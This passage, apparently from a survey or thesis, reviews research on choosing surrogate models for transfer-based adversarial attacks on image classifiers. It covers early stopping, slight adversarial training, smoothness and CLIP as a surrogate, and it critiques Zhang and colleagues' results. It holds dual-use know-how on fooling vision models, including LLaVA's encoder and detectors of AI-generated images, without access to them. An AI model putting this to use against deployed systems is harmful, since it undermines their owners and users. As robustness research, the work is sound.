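An attacker who can't inspect the target can't measure how well a surrogate's gradients match the target's. Researchers have therefore looked for properties of the surrogate that make transfer more likely. Most of those they have found concern the shape of the surrogate's loss and how it was trained. Several changes that improve transfer also make the surrogate a worse classifier.

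### Simple models and stable losses

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, gave an early systematic answer. Starting from the first-order account in the previous section, they identified three quantities that affect transfer. One is the size of the target's gradient, which the attacker can't choose, and another is gradient alignment. The third depends on the surrogate alone. It measures how much the surrogate's loss at an image would vary if the surrogate had learned from other samples of the same data:

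$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(y,x,\hat w)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(y,x,\hat w)\big]^2.$$

Here $\hat w$ denotes the weights learned by training on the sample $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose five copies of a surrogate, each trained on a different sample, have losses of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 on an attacked image. The variance is 0.004, and the attack works about equally well on every copy. If the losses are 0, 0.5, 2, 3.5 and 4, the mean is still 2 but the variance is 2.5. An attacker using the last copy would see a very successful attack, but it would have no effect on a target resembling the first copy.

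Demontis and colleagues connected this variance to complexity, meaning a learning algorithm's capacity to fit its training data. A complex model fits random quirks of its training sample, which gives its loss surface peaks that a model trained on another sample wouldn't have. An attack such as PGD tends to climb the nearest peak. A simpler model has fewer of these peaks, so the attack is more likely to move in a direction that also raises the target's loss.

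They tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, training each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. They trained a more complex and a less complex version of six kinds of classifier, including support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. The neural network versions differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The less complex versions were typically better surrogates, and the more complex ones were easier targets. Experiments on Android malware and photographs of faces supported the same conclusion.

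Demontis and colleagues chose the two versions to have similar test accuracy, so accuracy can't explain the difference between them. But their tasks had only two classes, and their neural networks had only two hidden layers of 50 neurons. They also warned that complexity is comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm. We therefore can't use their result to rank CLIP against a ResNet-50 by parameter count.

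### Stopping training early

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, applied a similar idea to deep networks. They saved a copy of each surrogate after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and computed attacks on these copies. They called a copy undertrained if it had trained for fewer steps than the copy with the lowest validation loss (the loss on images held out from training), which excludes copies that trained past that point and overfitted. By this definition, an undertrained surrogate is worse at its original task than the fully trained one.

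In a test with two separately trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the best surrogates were checkpoints from roughly epochs 20 to 40, well before the fully trained checkpoints at epochs 80 to 89. Adversarial examples made on these early surrogates transferred well to the target at almost every stage of its training, so the advantage didn't come from matching the target's stage. The table shows fully trained targets' accuracy under an iterated version of FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), where lower accuracy means better transfer.

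| Target | Attack from the best early ResNet-18 | Attack from the fully trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.2% | 22.4% |
| SENet-18 | 2.8% | 24.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.8% | 22.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 5.6% | 35.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.1% | 21.6% |

Choosing the best of many saved copies favors the early surrogates, but luck is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 to 30 points. The same epoch was also best against every target for all but one of the attacks that Miller and Vosoughi tried. The exception was a feature-level attack, for which undertraining still helped, but less. That attack reduced the ResNet-18 target's accuracy to 13.4% with the early surrogate and to 22.8% with the fully trained one.

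On ImageNet, the benefit of stopping the surrogate's training early depended more on its architecture. A ResNet-18 target had 5.3% accuracy under attacks from an early-stopped DenseNet-121 and 17.1% under attacks from a fully trained one. With MobileNetV2 as the surrogate, attacks from the fully trained model transferred slightly better to three of five targets.

Miller and Vosoughi attributed the effect to a less curved loss surface with fewer local peaks. This fits Nakkiran's black-and-white example, in which the network became fragile only with further training. If late training adds weaknesses specific to one network, an attack made on a network stopped early should rely more on weaknesses that other networks share.

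### A little adversarial training

Adversarial training is another way to change the surrogate. Its effect depends on the training budget, the size of the perturbations the network learns to withstand. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with ten budgets: 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Each budget limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the whole perturbation, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

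The budgets that helped were tiny. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a budget of 0.1 changes each value by about 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a budget of 1 by about 0.7. The transfer attacks could change each value by up to 16 on that scale, or 16/255 when values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that used this limit everywhere would have an $\ell_2$ norm of about 24, so the attacks computed on a surrogate trained at 0.1 could be about 240 times as large as the perturbations it was trained to resist.

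Springer and colleagues chose 1,000 ImageNet images, each from a different class, and assigned each image a random wrong class as the attack's target. They ran an iterative attack for 300 steps, using several techniques known to improve transfer. The table shows success rates with the logit loss, which is used to raise the target class's logit, the raw score that the network later converts to a probability.

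| Target | Training budget 0 | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50, second version | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The first four targets are convolutional networks, which build up an image's representation from small neighbouring regions. ViT and the CLIP model's image encoder are vision transformers, which split the image into patches and relate them to one another. Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 made CLIP predict the chosen class on only about 4 of the 1,000 images, but those computed on a slightly robust ResNet-50 did so on more than a quarter. CLIP was the target here, so these results don't show how well perturbations computed on CLIP transfer to ordinary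 classifiers.

Attacks on convolutional targets succeeded most often when the surrogate's training budget was about 0.1, although the best budget depends partly on the loss. With ordinary cross-entropy, a surrogate trained at 1 beat one trained at 0.1 on eight of the ten targets. The advantage of slight robustness over none is much more consistent than the best budget. At the largest training budgets, success declined against all the ordinary targets.

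Springer and colleagues explained the rise and fall in terms of non-robust features. An attack on an ordinary network may exploit a few extremely fragile patterns that other networks don't use. Slight adversarial training makes those patterns unreliable for the surrogate but leaves many moderately fragile ones, which other networks do use. A highly robust surrogate doesn't use most of these either, so an attack on it doesn't change much of what an ordinary target relies on.

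To test this, they altered 990 starting images to match each of ten other images in the surrogate's internal representation. They then measured the cosine similarity of the same pairs' representations in each target. For VGG-16, similarity rose from 0.333 with an ordinary surrogate to 0.528 at a training budget of 0.1, then fell back to 0.333 at a budget of 5. For ViT, it rose from 0.066 to a peak of 0.206, then fell to 0.086. For CLIP, it rose from 0.529 to a peak of 0.613 at a budget of 1, then fell to 0.566. Similarity peaked near the training budgets that gave the best targeted attacks.

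This supports the account, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of shared features. Matching two representations also takes many gradient steps on the surrogate, so a smoother loss could improve the result even if the networks' features overlapped no more than before.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity together

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, separated these two effects. (They are a different team from the one behind *MF-CLIP*.) They measured a surrogate's smoothness as

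$$\sigma_{\mathcal{F},\mathcal{D}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma(\nabla_x^2 \ell_{\mathcal{F}}(x,y))\big],$$

where $\nabla_x^2 \ell_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixel values, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ is its dominant eigenvalue. A smaller value means a smoother surrogate, whose gradient changes less as the image changes.

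If $H$ is the Hessian, moving from $x$ to $x+\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, whose length is at most the dominant eigenvalue times the length of $\delta$. Suppose two surrogates each have a gradient of length 2, and the perturbation has length 0.5. If the first surrogate's dominant eigenvalue is 0.4, its gradient can change by at most about 0.2, so its direction stays nearly the same. If the second's is 40, its gradient could change by about 20 and point in a very different direction. Even if the first step on the second surrogate matched the target's gradient, that would be little help in predicting where later steps would lead.

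Smoothness can't make up for a gradient that points in the wrong direction for the target. Zhang, Hu and colleagues adapted an earlier theorem to derive a lower bound on the probability of transfer, which under their assumptions has the form

$$C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}.$$

Here $\underline{S}$ is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients over the data, and $C$ and $k$ are positive. A smoother surrogate raises the bound, and the surrogate's errors on clean images lower it. Because the bound uses the lowest similarity over all images, it is more useful for showing whether each property helps or hurts transfer than for predicting a success rate.

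Adversarial training affects both properties. At an image where the ordinary loss is at a local minimum, the largest rise in loss that a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can cause is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\nabla_x^2 \ell)\,\epsilon^2.$$

Training to reduce that rise therefore penalises curvature, and does so more heavily at larger budgets. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at increasing budgets. At small budgets, curvature fell steeply while gradient similarity to the targets declined slowly. At larger budgets, the surrogates were already smooth, so increasing the budget further helped little, but similarity kept falling. Transfer therefore improved at first and then worsened as the budget grew.

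This agrees with Springer and colleagues that too much robustness hurts transfer, but gives a different reason for the early gain. Even at small training budgets, the surrogate's gradient was already becoming less similar to the target's. Transfer improved because the surrogate also became smoother, which more than made up for the slightly worse gradient direction.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggested that similarity falls because adversarially perturbed images differ from natural ones, so the surrogate and target learn from different data distributions. They tested the idea with data augmentations, which also change the training distribution. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, Cutmix pastes part of one image into another, and Cutout hides part of an image. They also tested label smoothing, which changes the labels to make the network less certain. All four reduced gradient similarity,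 and stronger versions generally reduced it more.

The paper also tests three direct ways of making a surrogate smoother. Input gradient regularisation penalises large loss gradients with respect to the pixels, and Jacobian regularisation penalises outputs that change quickly with the pixels. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains towards weights where small changes barely raise the loss. The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks on VGG-16 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, with the strongest version of each augmentation.

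| How the surrogate was trained | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| Mixup | 27.6% | 11.5% |
| Cutmix | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| Cutout | 53.1% | 25.1% |
| Label smoothing | 46.8% | 9.1% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 52.1% |
| Input gradient regularisation | 93.2% | 62.5% |
| SAM | 94.1% | 58.7% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 96.6% | 76.6% |

These results changed the conclusion from 2018 that simpler, smoother models make better surrogates. Regularising the input gradient or the Jacobian made surrogates smoother than SAM did, but SAM often transferred as well or better because it preserved more gradient similarity. Against DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the surrogate with input gradient regularisation succeeded 63.7% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the ordinary surrogate and 88.5% for SAM. At 16/255, the regularised surrogate did slightly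 better than the ordinary one, with 99.9% against 98.6%. Smoothness may have mattered more at 16/255 because larger perturbations move further across the loss surface.

### When the target is also robust

These comparisons mainly concern ordinary targets. Springer and colleagues found that more robust surrogates worked better against adversarially trained targets, and two studies from 2026 examined this dependence on the target more closely.

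Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across a large collection of public models. They called models designed to resist attacks "defended" and the rest "undefended". To choose defended surrogates, they ranked the models by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and took the weakest, median and strongest. The table shows how many points the targets' accuracy fell, averaged over the nine attacks. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

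| Target | Undefended surrogates | Weakest defended | Median defended | Strongest defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Attacks transferred better on average when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. LGV, an attack that continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate, was an exception. With the strongest defended surrogate, it lowered the accuracy of undefended CIFAR-10 targets by 89.5 points, almost as much as with undefended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removed the surrogate's robustness. If so, how a surrogate was first trained matters less than which features it relies on when the attacker computes the perturbation.

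Fenaux and colleagues then asked whether more robust defended models make better or worse surrogates. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used those ten as surrogates against the other defended models. Across the nine attacks, the correlations between a surrogate's robustness and how well attacks from it transferred ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. They concluded that white-box robustness was not a significant factor.

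Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a relationship. A correlation of 0.5 among ten models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. A correlation coefficient also measures only a straight-line trend. If five equally spaced levels of robustness gave transfer scores of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation would be zero even though robustness clearly mattered. Still, the result shows that an attacker can't expect the most robust available surrogate to be the best, even against robust targets.

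*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B on 500 ImageNet-style images that every model classified correctly. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that network every time but fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images. Examples made on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore be poor surrogates for each other if only one is adversarially trained.

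Among the four robust models, PGD transferred 5.8% of the time on average. That is low, but robust models are hard to fool even with full access. A white-box attack fooled the robust ViT-B on only 42.0% of images, and the attack from Swin-B fooled it on 13.6%, about a third as many. Wang and colleagues also mapped the pixels to which each model's loss was sensitive. The maps of different robust models overlapped, mostly on the object in the picture, while those of ordinary models had almost nothing in common.

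A similar pattern appeared when CLIP was the image encoder inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Attacks made with the ordinary CLIP encoder caused wrong answers on 35.0% of questions when LLaVA used that encoder, but on between 0% and 0.6% when it used any of three robust encoders. Attacks transferred between the robust encoders at rates of 6.0% to 11.8%. CLIP was a very poor surrogate here, but all the other encoders were robust, so the test doesn't show whether CLIP would be a poor surrogate for ordinary classifiers.

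### Do the studies conflict?

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the surrogates' robustness and the choice of targets. Springer and colleagues compared surrogates with no robustness, very little and a lot. In a version of their representation test on CIFAR-10, similarity to ordinary targets peaked at training budgets of 0.03 to 0.05. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from a benchmark that tests CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 per value, which allows an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.74, more than 30 times larger. Their ranking therefore probably included few surrogates in the range where Springer and colleagues found the peak. It also measured transfer to defended targets, whereas the peak was for ordinary ones.

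The attack's perturbation budget explains another difference. Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks from defended surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet targets by only 5 to 8 points at 4/255. At the same budget, Wang and colleagues' attack from the robust to the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on 5.6% of images, which looks similar, although the two studies measured success differently. When Wang and colleagues raised the budget to 16/255, PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled the ordinary ConvNeXt-B on 68.0% of images and the ordinary ViT-B on 71.4%. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the rates were only 8.8% and 3.0%.

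The comparison also changes the surrogate's architecture, so robustness may not explain the whole gap, though it could plausibly have a large effect at this budget. An attacker can barely change the features a robust surrogate uses at 4/255, but can change them substantially at 16/255, and ordinary networks use many of the same features.

Wang and colleagues argue that the high untargeted success rates at 16/255 may come from general damage to the picture instead of a weakness that the models share. Perturbation size alone can't explain these rates, since the ordinary ResNet-50's perturbations had the same limit and rarely worked. Still, a perturbation that hides the object could fool many models without exploiting a fragile pattern they share. The targeted results from Springer and colleagues are stronger evidence of shared features because general damage would rarely produce the one chosen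 class out of 1,000.

Researchers still disagree about why slight robustness helps. Springer and colleagues point to greater overlap between features, while Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that gradient similarity fell and credited smoothness. Both could be right, since one group measured representations after 300 attack steps and the other measured gradients at the original image. Varying smoothness while holding similarity fixed would help decide between the two explanations.

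### Accuracy and breadth of training

A surrogate has to classify the images reasonably well, and errors on clean images lower the bound that Zhang, Hu and colleagues derived. Beyond that point, none of these studies shows that higher accuracy causes better transfer. Demontis and colleagues found differences in transfer between surrogates of similar accuracy, and Miller and Vosoughi usually got better results from surrogates with a higher validation loss. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' experiments, the augmentations that gave the best generalisation gave the worst transfer, contrary to an earlier claim they cite that surrogates which generalise better also transfer better. Those augmentations also changed gradient similarity, so the result doesn't show that accuracy itself harms transfer.

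Breadth of training isn't an established cause either, because none of these studies varied it while keeping the architecture and training method fixed. Most of the image surrogates were trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or smaller collections. The augmentation experiments come closest to testing breadth, and they suggest that training on a different distribution from the target's can reduce gradient similarity. The size of any such effect for CLIP is unknown, because its web images include many ordinary photographs and differ from ImageNet in other ways than the blended or partly hidden photographs in those experiments do.

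## The case for foundation models as surrogates, and the results against it

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model trained on far broader data than ImageNet should make a better surrogate, but their own tests of CLIP contradicted this. *Mutual-Modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation* also stressed the choice of surrogate and built its attack on CLIP.

### The argument for broad training

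Zhang and colleagues treated an attack as a kind of image generation. They cited work that generates images from CLIP's embeddings and reasoned that a model useful for generating images should also be useful for generating perturbations.

The argument for foundation models starts from the claim that a perturbation consists of non-robust features, which a model can generate only for images it recognises. For example, a network that never learned to tell a beagle from a basset hound has no breed-specific pattern for the attack to reverse. Transfer is also weaker the less the surrogate and the target have learned in common. The attacker doesn't know what the target has learned, so the best choice is the model with the broadest training, which is the most likely to have learned the same things.

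This gives two guidelines for choosing a surrogate: it should recognise the images under attack, and what it has learned should be close to what the target has learned. The 2025 revision merges them into one principle, that the surrogate's training data should be diverse enough to approximate what potential targets have learned.

The argument's starting claim comes from Ilyas and colleagues and is a reasonable approximation here. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations are exceptions, but Crawford and colleagues found hardly any perturbations specific to one network at 8/255, half the budget that Zhang and colleagues allow. The argument's steps about recognition and knowledge are weaker.

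### Recognising an image and sharing its fragile patterns

If "recognise" means that the surrogate has learned the classes in question, results in the 2025 revision count against the first guideline. BIA, one of the existing attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, uses a generator network trained on ImageNet, whose classes include more than 100 dog breeds but no satellite views of land use. The table shows how many points of accuracy each target lost to one version of BIA on Oxford Pets (37 cat and dog breeds) and on EuroSAT (satellite photographs in ten land-use classes).

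| Target | Drop on Pets | Drop on EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 23.88 | 70.20 |
| RegNetX-1.6GF | 22.95 | 82.79 |
| ResNet-18 | 13.79 | 65.11 |

The attack did far more damage on the unfamiliar images, so an attack can succeed even if the surrogate hasn't learned the target's classes. But unfamiliarity doesn't necessarily help, since classifiers of satellite photographs may be easier to fool.

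"Recognise" could instead mean that the surrogate's features are good enough for a simple classifier to separate the classes. ImageNet networks meet this standard even on satellite photographs. In the original evaluation of CLIP, a linear classifier on the features of a supervised ResNet-101 scored 97.1% on EuroSAT. But nearly every well-trained network would then qualify, so the guideline would not help an attacker choose between them.

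The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise that recognition is necessary for generating the right features. Recognition would have to be close to sufficient, but two networks can recognise the same image by different fragile patterns. Li, Wang and colleagues pointed out that encoders trained without labels fit this description, since their representations work well for classification but perturbations transfer poorly between them and supervised networks.

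*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) applies the gradient alignment requirement to models like CLIP. It argues that attacks on these models are especially likely to follow directions specific to the surrogate, because the attacks disrupt the match between image and text and so depend on how the surrogate links the two.

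CLIP and ImageNet classifiers share some fragile directions. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) tested an attack that uses only the target's predicted labels and chooses where to search using gradients from surrogates. The target was a large CLIP model, and the surrogates were up to five networks pre-trained on ImageNet. On 1,000 images that all six models classified correctly, adding surrogates significantly improved the attack. However, this attacker can test each direction with a query, so a surrogate's gradient only has to be more useful than a random direction. The result also doesn't guarantee that attacks made with CLIP as the surrogate would transfer to ImageNet classifiers.

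### Why covering the target's knowledge may not be enough

The guideline about knowledge depends on what counts as divergence. Suppose the target classifies cars by model. CLIP's knowledge covers cars and many other subjects. If those other subjects count as divergence, CLIP is further from the target than a model trained only on cars, and under the guideline the narrower model is the better surrogate. The argument for CLIP holds only if divergence counts what the surrogate lacks of the target's knowledge and treats any extra knowledge as harmless.

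A small calculation suggests that the extra knowledge can do harm. Let the target rely on $m$ fragile patterns, and let the surrogate rely on all of those and some others, $n$ in total. Assume that the patterns respond to perpendicular changes in the image and are equally steep. Each model's gradient is then a sum of perpendicular vectors of equal length, and the gradient alignment is

$$\cos(g_S, g_T) = \frac{m}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}.$$

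If the target uses 4 patterns and the surrogate uses the same 4, the alignment is 1. It falls to 0.5 if the surrogate uses 16 patterns including those 4, and to 0.2 if it uses 100. The surrogate with 100 patterns covers everything the target relies on, but when the perturbation's overall length is limited, its attack raises the target's loss only a fifth as much as the target's own gradient would, because most of the perturbation goes into patterns the target ignores.

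Real models are more complicated. Under a per-pixel limit, an attack can change patterns in different pixels all at once, so those patterns don't compete for the budget. A loss over class scores can also concentrate the attack on patterns that separate the listed classes. A feature-level attack lacks that restriction, so it's more likely to change patterns that don't separate them. The premises don't imply that the broadest model is the best surrogate, though none of this proves that CLIP's breadth hurts it.

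A one-sided measure fits the evidence better in one respect, because transfer is often one-sided. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, each built on a fixed, pre-trained image encoder. Perturbations computed on DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained without labels, had success rates of 0.31 against a detector based on CLIP and 0.28 against one based on Swin, a vision transformer. When DINOv2 was the target, the success rate was only 0.08 to 0.10. A distance between two models is the same in both directions, so distance alone can't explain these results. Part of the difference probably comes from the target, since some models are harder to fool whatever the surrogate. Divergence may still matter, but it would be only one of the factors that determine transfer.

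### Nine surrogates compared

Zhang and colleagues tested their argument in the 2023 version with nine surrogates. They attacked images from Oxford Pets and Stanford Cars (196 models of car) and measured the effect on three convolutional targets, which gives six results per surrogate. They applied FGSM at 16/255 to the surrogate's features, so models without a class layer can be compared directly with classifiers. The attack didn't use a classifier built from class names, so a poor result with CLIP can't be blamed on that classifier.

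The table gives the mean success rate for eight of the surrogates. It omits the ninth, a third supervised model with a lower rate than SimCLR's. The training data column describes the standard published models, which the paper presumably used but doesn't identify.

| Surrogate | Training signal | Training images | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | ImageNet | 8.45 |
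| SimCLR ResNet-50 | Contrastive, images only | ImageNet | 7.97 |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | ImageNet | 7.71 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | ImageNet | 6.43 |
| BEiT | Predicting codes for hidden patches | ImageNet | 5.56 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Contrastive, images and captions | 400 million web images | 5.21 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Contrastive, images and captions | 400 million web images | 4.37 |
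| MoCo | Contrastive, images only | ImageNet | 3.24 |

Two of the printed means are slightly wrong. BEiT's six results average 5.68 and CLIP ViT-B/16's average 5.23, but neither correction changes the order.

The clearest result comes from comparing models with the same type of backbone. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 3.34 points below the supervised one, and its ViT-B/16 scored 3.24 points below. Both CLIP rates were around 60% of the supervised model's. If the attacks covered both full test sets (3,669 pet images and 8,041 car images), the choice of images adds an error of roughly a quarter of a point to each mean, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than three points. But each row represents a single trained model, and another training run of the same kind might score differently.

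All the rates are low, partly because FGSM takes only one step. If the rates are drops in accuracy, as in the 2025 version, even the best surrogate lowered the targets' accuracy by less than nine points, at a budget where much stronger results are common. In the 2025 version, ILPD, an existing feature-level attack, was computed on a ResNet-50 and lowered the accuracy of three convolutional targets on Pets and Cars by an average of 18.3 points. That is more than twice the 7.71 for the supervised ResNet-50 in 2023, so changing the attack may matter more than any change of surrogate in the table.

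Low rates also make the ranking harder to interpret, because any noise at 16/255 degrades a picture somewhat. If random noise of that size accounted for three points of each rate, MoCo's attack would have added almost nothing, and CLIP's ResNet-50 would have added between a quarter and a third as much as the supervised one, instead of 57%. If random noise had no effect, the ratios would not change.

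### Only the CLIP models test broad training

Most of the models in the table learned from the same dataset, ImageNet, even though the table appears to compare ordinary classifiers with foundation models. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) pre-trained SimCLR on ImageNet and compared it with supervised networks pre-trained on the same data. *Teaching Matters* (2022) describes BEiT as pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes. The standard MAE and MoCo models were also pre-trained on ImageNet.

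BEiT is a slightly mixed case because it had indirect contact with broader data. It learns by predicting a code for each hidden patch, and the codes come from a network in DALL-E, OpenAI's early image generator. *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?* (2021) points out that this network had already learned from a large, loosely labelled dataset. The same study trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with much simpler codes that needed no pre-training, and accuracy didn't fall significantly. The broader data therefore seems to contribute little to BEiT's accuracy, though the study didn't measure attack transfer.

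So only the two CLIP models test the claim that broad training makes a better surrogate. Their results contradict it, but they don't show that broad training is harmful, because both fall within the ImageNet models' range of 3.24 to 8.45. MoCo was the worst surrogate in the table, and it wasn't trained on CLIP's 400 million web images.

The targets' training history also matters, but the 2023 version doesn't state it. Oxford Pets has only 3,680 training images, and it's common to start from ImageNet weights when a dataset is that small. If the targets started this way, they had learned from the same photographs as the ImageNet surrogates, but not the same ones as CLIP. CLIP's lower scores would then agree with the guideline about divergent knowledge, and only the assumption that CLIP's knowledge was closest to the targets' would be wrong. The comparison would also fall outside the no-box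 setting, because the ImageNet surrogates would share part of the targets' training data. MoCo's result would still need another explanation.

### SimCLR doesn't fit the pattern

In Zhang and colleagues' table, SimCLR, which learned without labels, beat two of the three supervised models. This contradicts their statement that the supervised models held a consistent lead. SimCLR's advantage over the supervised ResNet-50 is only 0.26 points, too small to show that it is better, but even a tie counts against any account in which a good surrogate needs labels.

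SimCLR can also be used to test the guideline about recognition. The SimCLR paper reports the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the features of its ResNet-50 and of a supervised ResNet-50. SimCLR scored 50.3% on Cars and 83.6% on Pets, compared with 66.7% and 91.5% for the supervised network. The supervised network was clearly better at telling the classes apart, but the two were about equally good as surrogates.

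CLIP departs from the guideline in the other direction. In its original evaluation, a linear classifier on CLIP's ResNet-50 features scored 78.3% on Cars and 88.2% on Pets, compared with 50.1% and 92.3% for a supervised ResNet-101. Yet attacks made with CLIP's ResNet-50 transferred far less well than those made with a supervised ResNet-50, averaged over the two datasets. The linear classifier tests trained a new classifier on the features, so they don't measure how widely CLIP separates classes without one, which is the basis of Zhang and colleagues' explanation. But they make it hard to argue that CLIP transfers poorly because its features lack information about the images.

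SimCLR and MoCo are both contrastive methods that use only images, yet SimCLR scored 7.97 and MoCo 3.24. This difference of 4.73 points is larger than the gap between CLIP and the supervised models. If two such similar methods can differ this much, a gap of about three points could come from details of how a model was built or attacked, rather than from anything as general as broad training or contrastive learning.

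SimCLR's result conflicts less than it seems to with those of Li, Wang and colleagues, who found poor transfer between SimCLR and supervised networks on CIFAR-10. SimCLR matched a supervised surrogate that transferred poorly under a one-step attack, so its own perturbations didn't have to transfer well. The contrastive model on CIFAR-10 was also far less accurate than supervised networks are on that dataset, whereas SimCLR's ResNet-50 reached 69.3% on ImageNet, 6.8 points behind its supervised counterpart. Encoders that classify images more similarly may also have more fragile patterns in common, though neither experiment tested this.

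### The 2025 comparison

In the 2025 revision, Zhang and colleagues repeated the central comparison on seven datasets instead of two, adding flowers, food, indoor and outdoor scenes, satellite photographs and human actions to the original pets and cars. They used only ResNet-50 surrogates, which removed the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Unmodified CLIP again performed worse than the ImageNet model, but a version of CLIP they fine-tuned on the images under attack performed better than both.

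This makes it much less likely that the 2023 gap was peculiar to two datasets with closely related classes. It is weaker evidence of the gap's size, because the revision shows the comparison as a chart and doesn't explain how the attack turned unmodified CLIP's embeddings into a loss. The same team ran both comparisons, so any shared choice, such as how it trained the targets, could affect both.

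In both versions' tests, perturbations computed on unmodified CLIP transferred less well to convolutional classifiers than those computed on an ImageNet network with a similar backbone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to narrow margins between neighbouring classes, but neither comparison varies the margin by itself. Replacing an ImageNet classifier with CLIP changes the training images, the supervision (captions instead of class labels) and the loss (contrastive instead of classification) all at once. To isolate the effect of broad training, an experiment would have to train the same network with the same loss on a narrow and a broad set of images, then attack the same targets with perturbations computed on each model.

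## Representational capacity, discrimination and margin

Zhang and colleagues first explained CLIP's poor transfer in the 2023 version of their paper, *Introducing Foundation Models as Surrogate Models*. They plotted CLIP's embeddings of Oxford Pets images and saw two large clusters, one of cats and one of dogs, with narrow gaps between the breeds in each. They took the clusters as a sign of strong representational capacity and the narrow gaps as a sign of weak discrimination. They argued that an attack has to make a classifier confuse one class with another, so a surrogate that barely separates the classes produces weak perturbations.

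### Telling the three notions apart

Representational capacity is the range of visual distinctions that a model's embeddings can express. It doesn't depend on any particular list of classes. Discrimination is how well the embeddings separate the classes of a given task, so a model can discriminate well on one task and badly on another. An image's margin is its similarity to its own class minus its similarity to the nearest other class.

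By these definitions, the two clusters show good discrimination between cats and dogs. The narrow gaps suggest weaker discrimination among the 37 breeds. Neither observation measures capacity. Training a new classifier on the embeddings is a better test, because the classifier can find breed information that a plot doesn't show. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's features do well on Pets, as the previous section showed, so the features contain most of the breed information.

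Suppose each embedding had only two coordinates. The first is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the second is 0 for a typical beagle and 0.02 for a typical basset hound. On a plot, the two breeds would look like a single point far from the cats. If every dog's second coordinate were less than 0.01 from its breed's typical value, a linear classifier could separate the breeds perfectly. If the dogs varied by up to 0.03 instead, the breeds would overlap and no classifier could fully separate them, even though the gap between the typical dogs would still be 0.02.

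### The margin formula

With $v$ for the image's embedding, $t_k$ for the vector of class $k$ and $y$ for the correct class, the margin is

$$m(x) = \langle v, t_y\rangle - \max_{k \ne y}\langle v, t_k\rangle.$$

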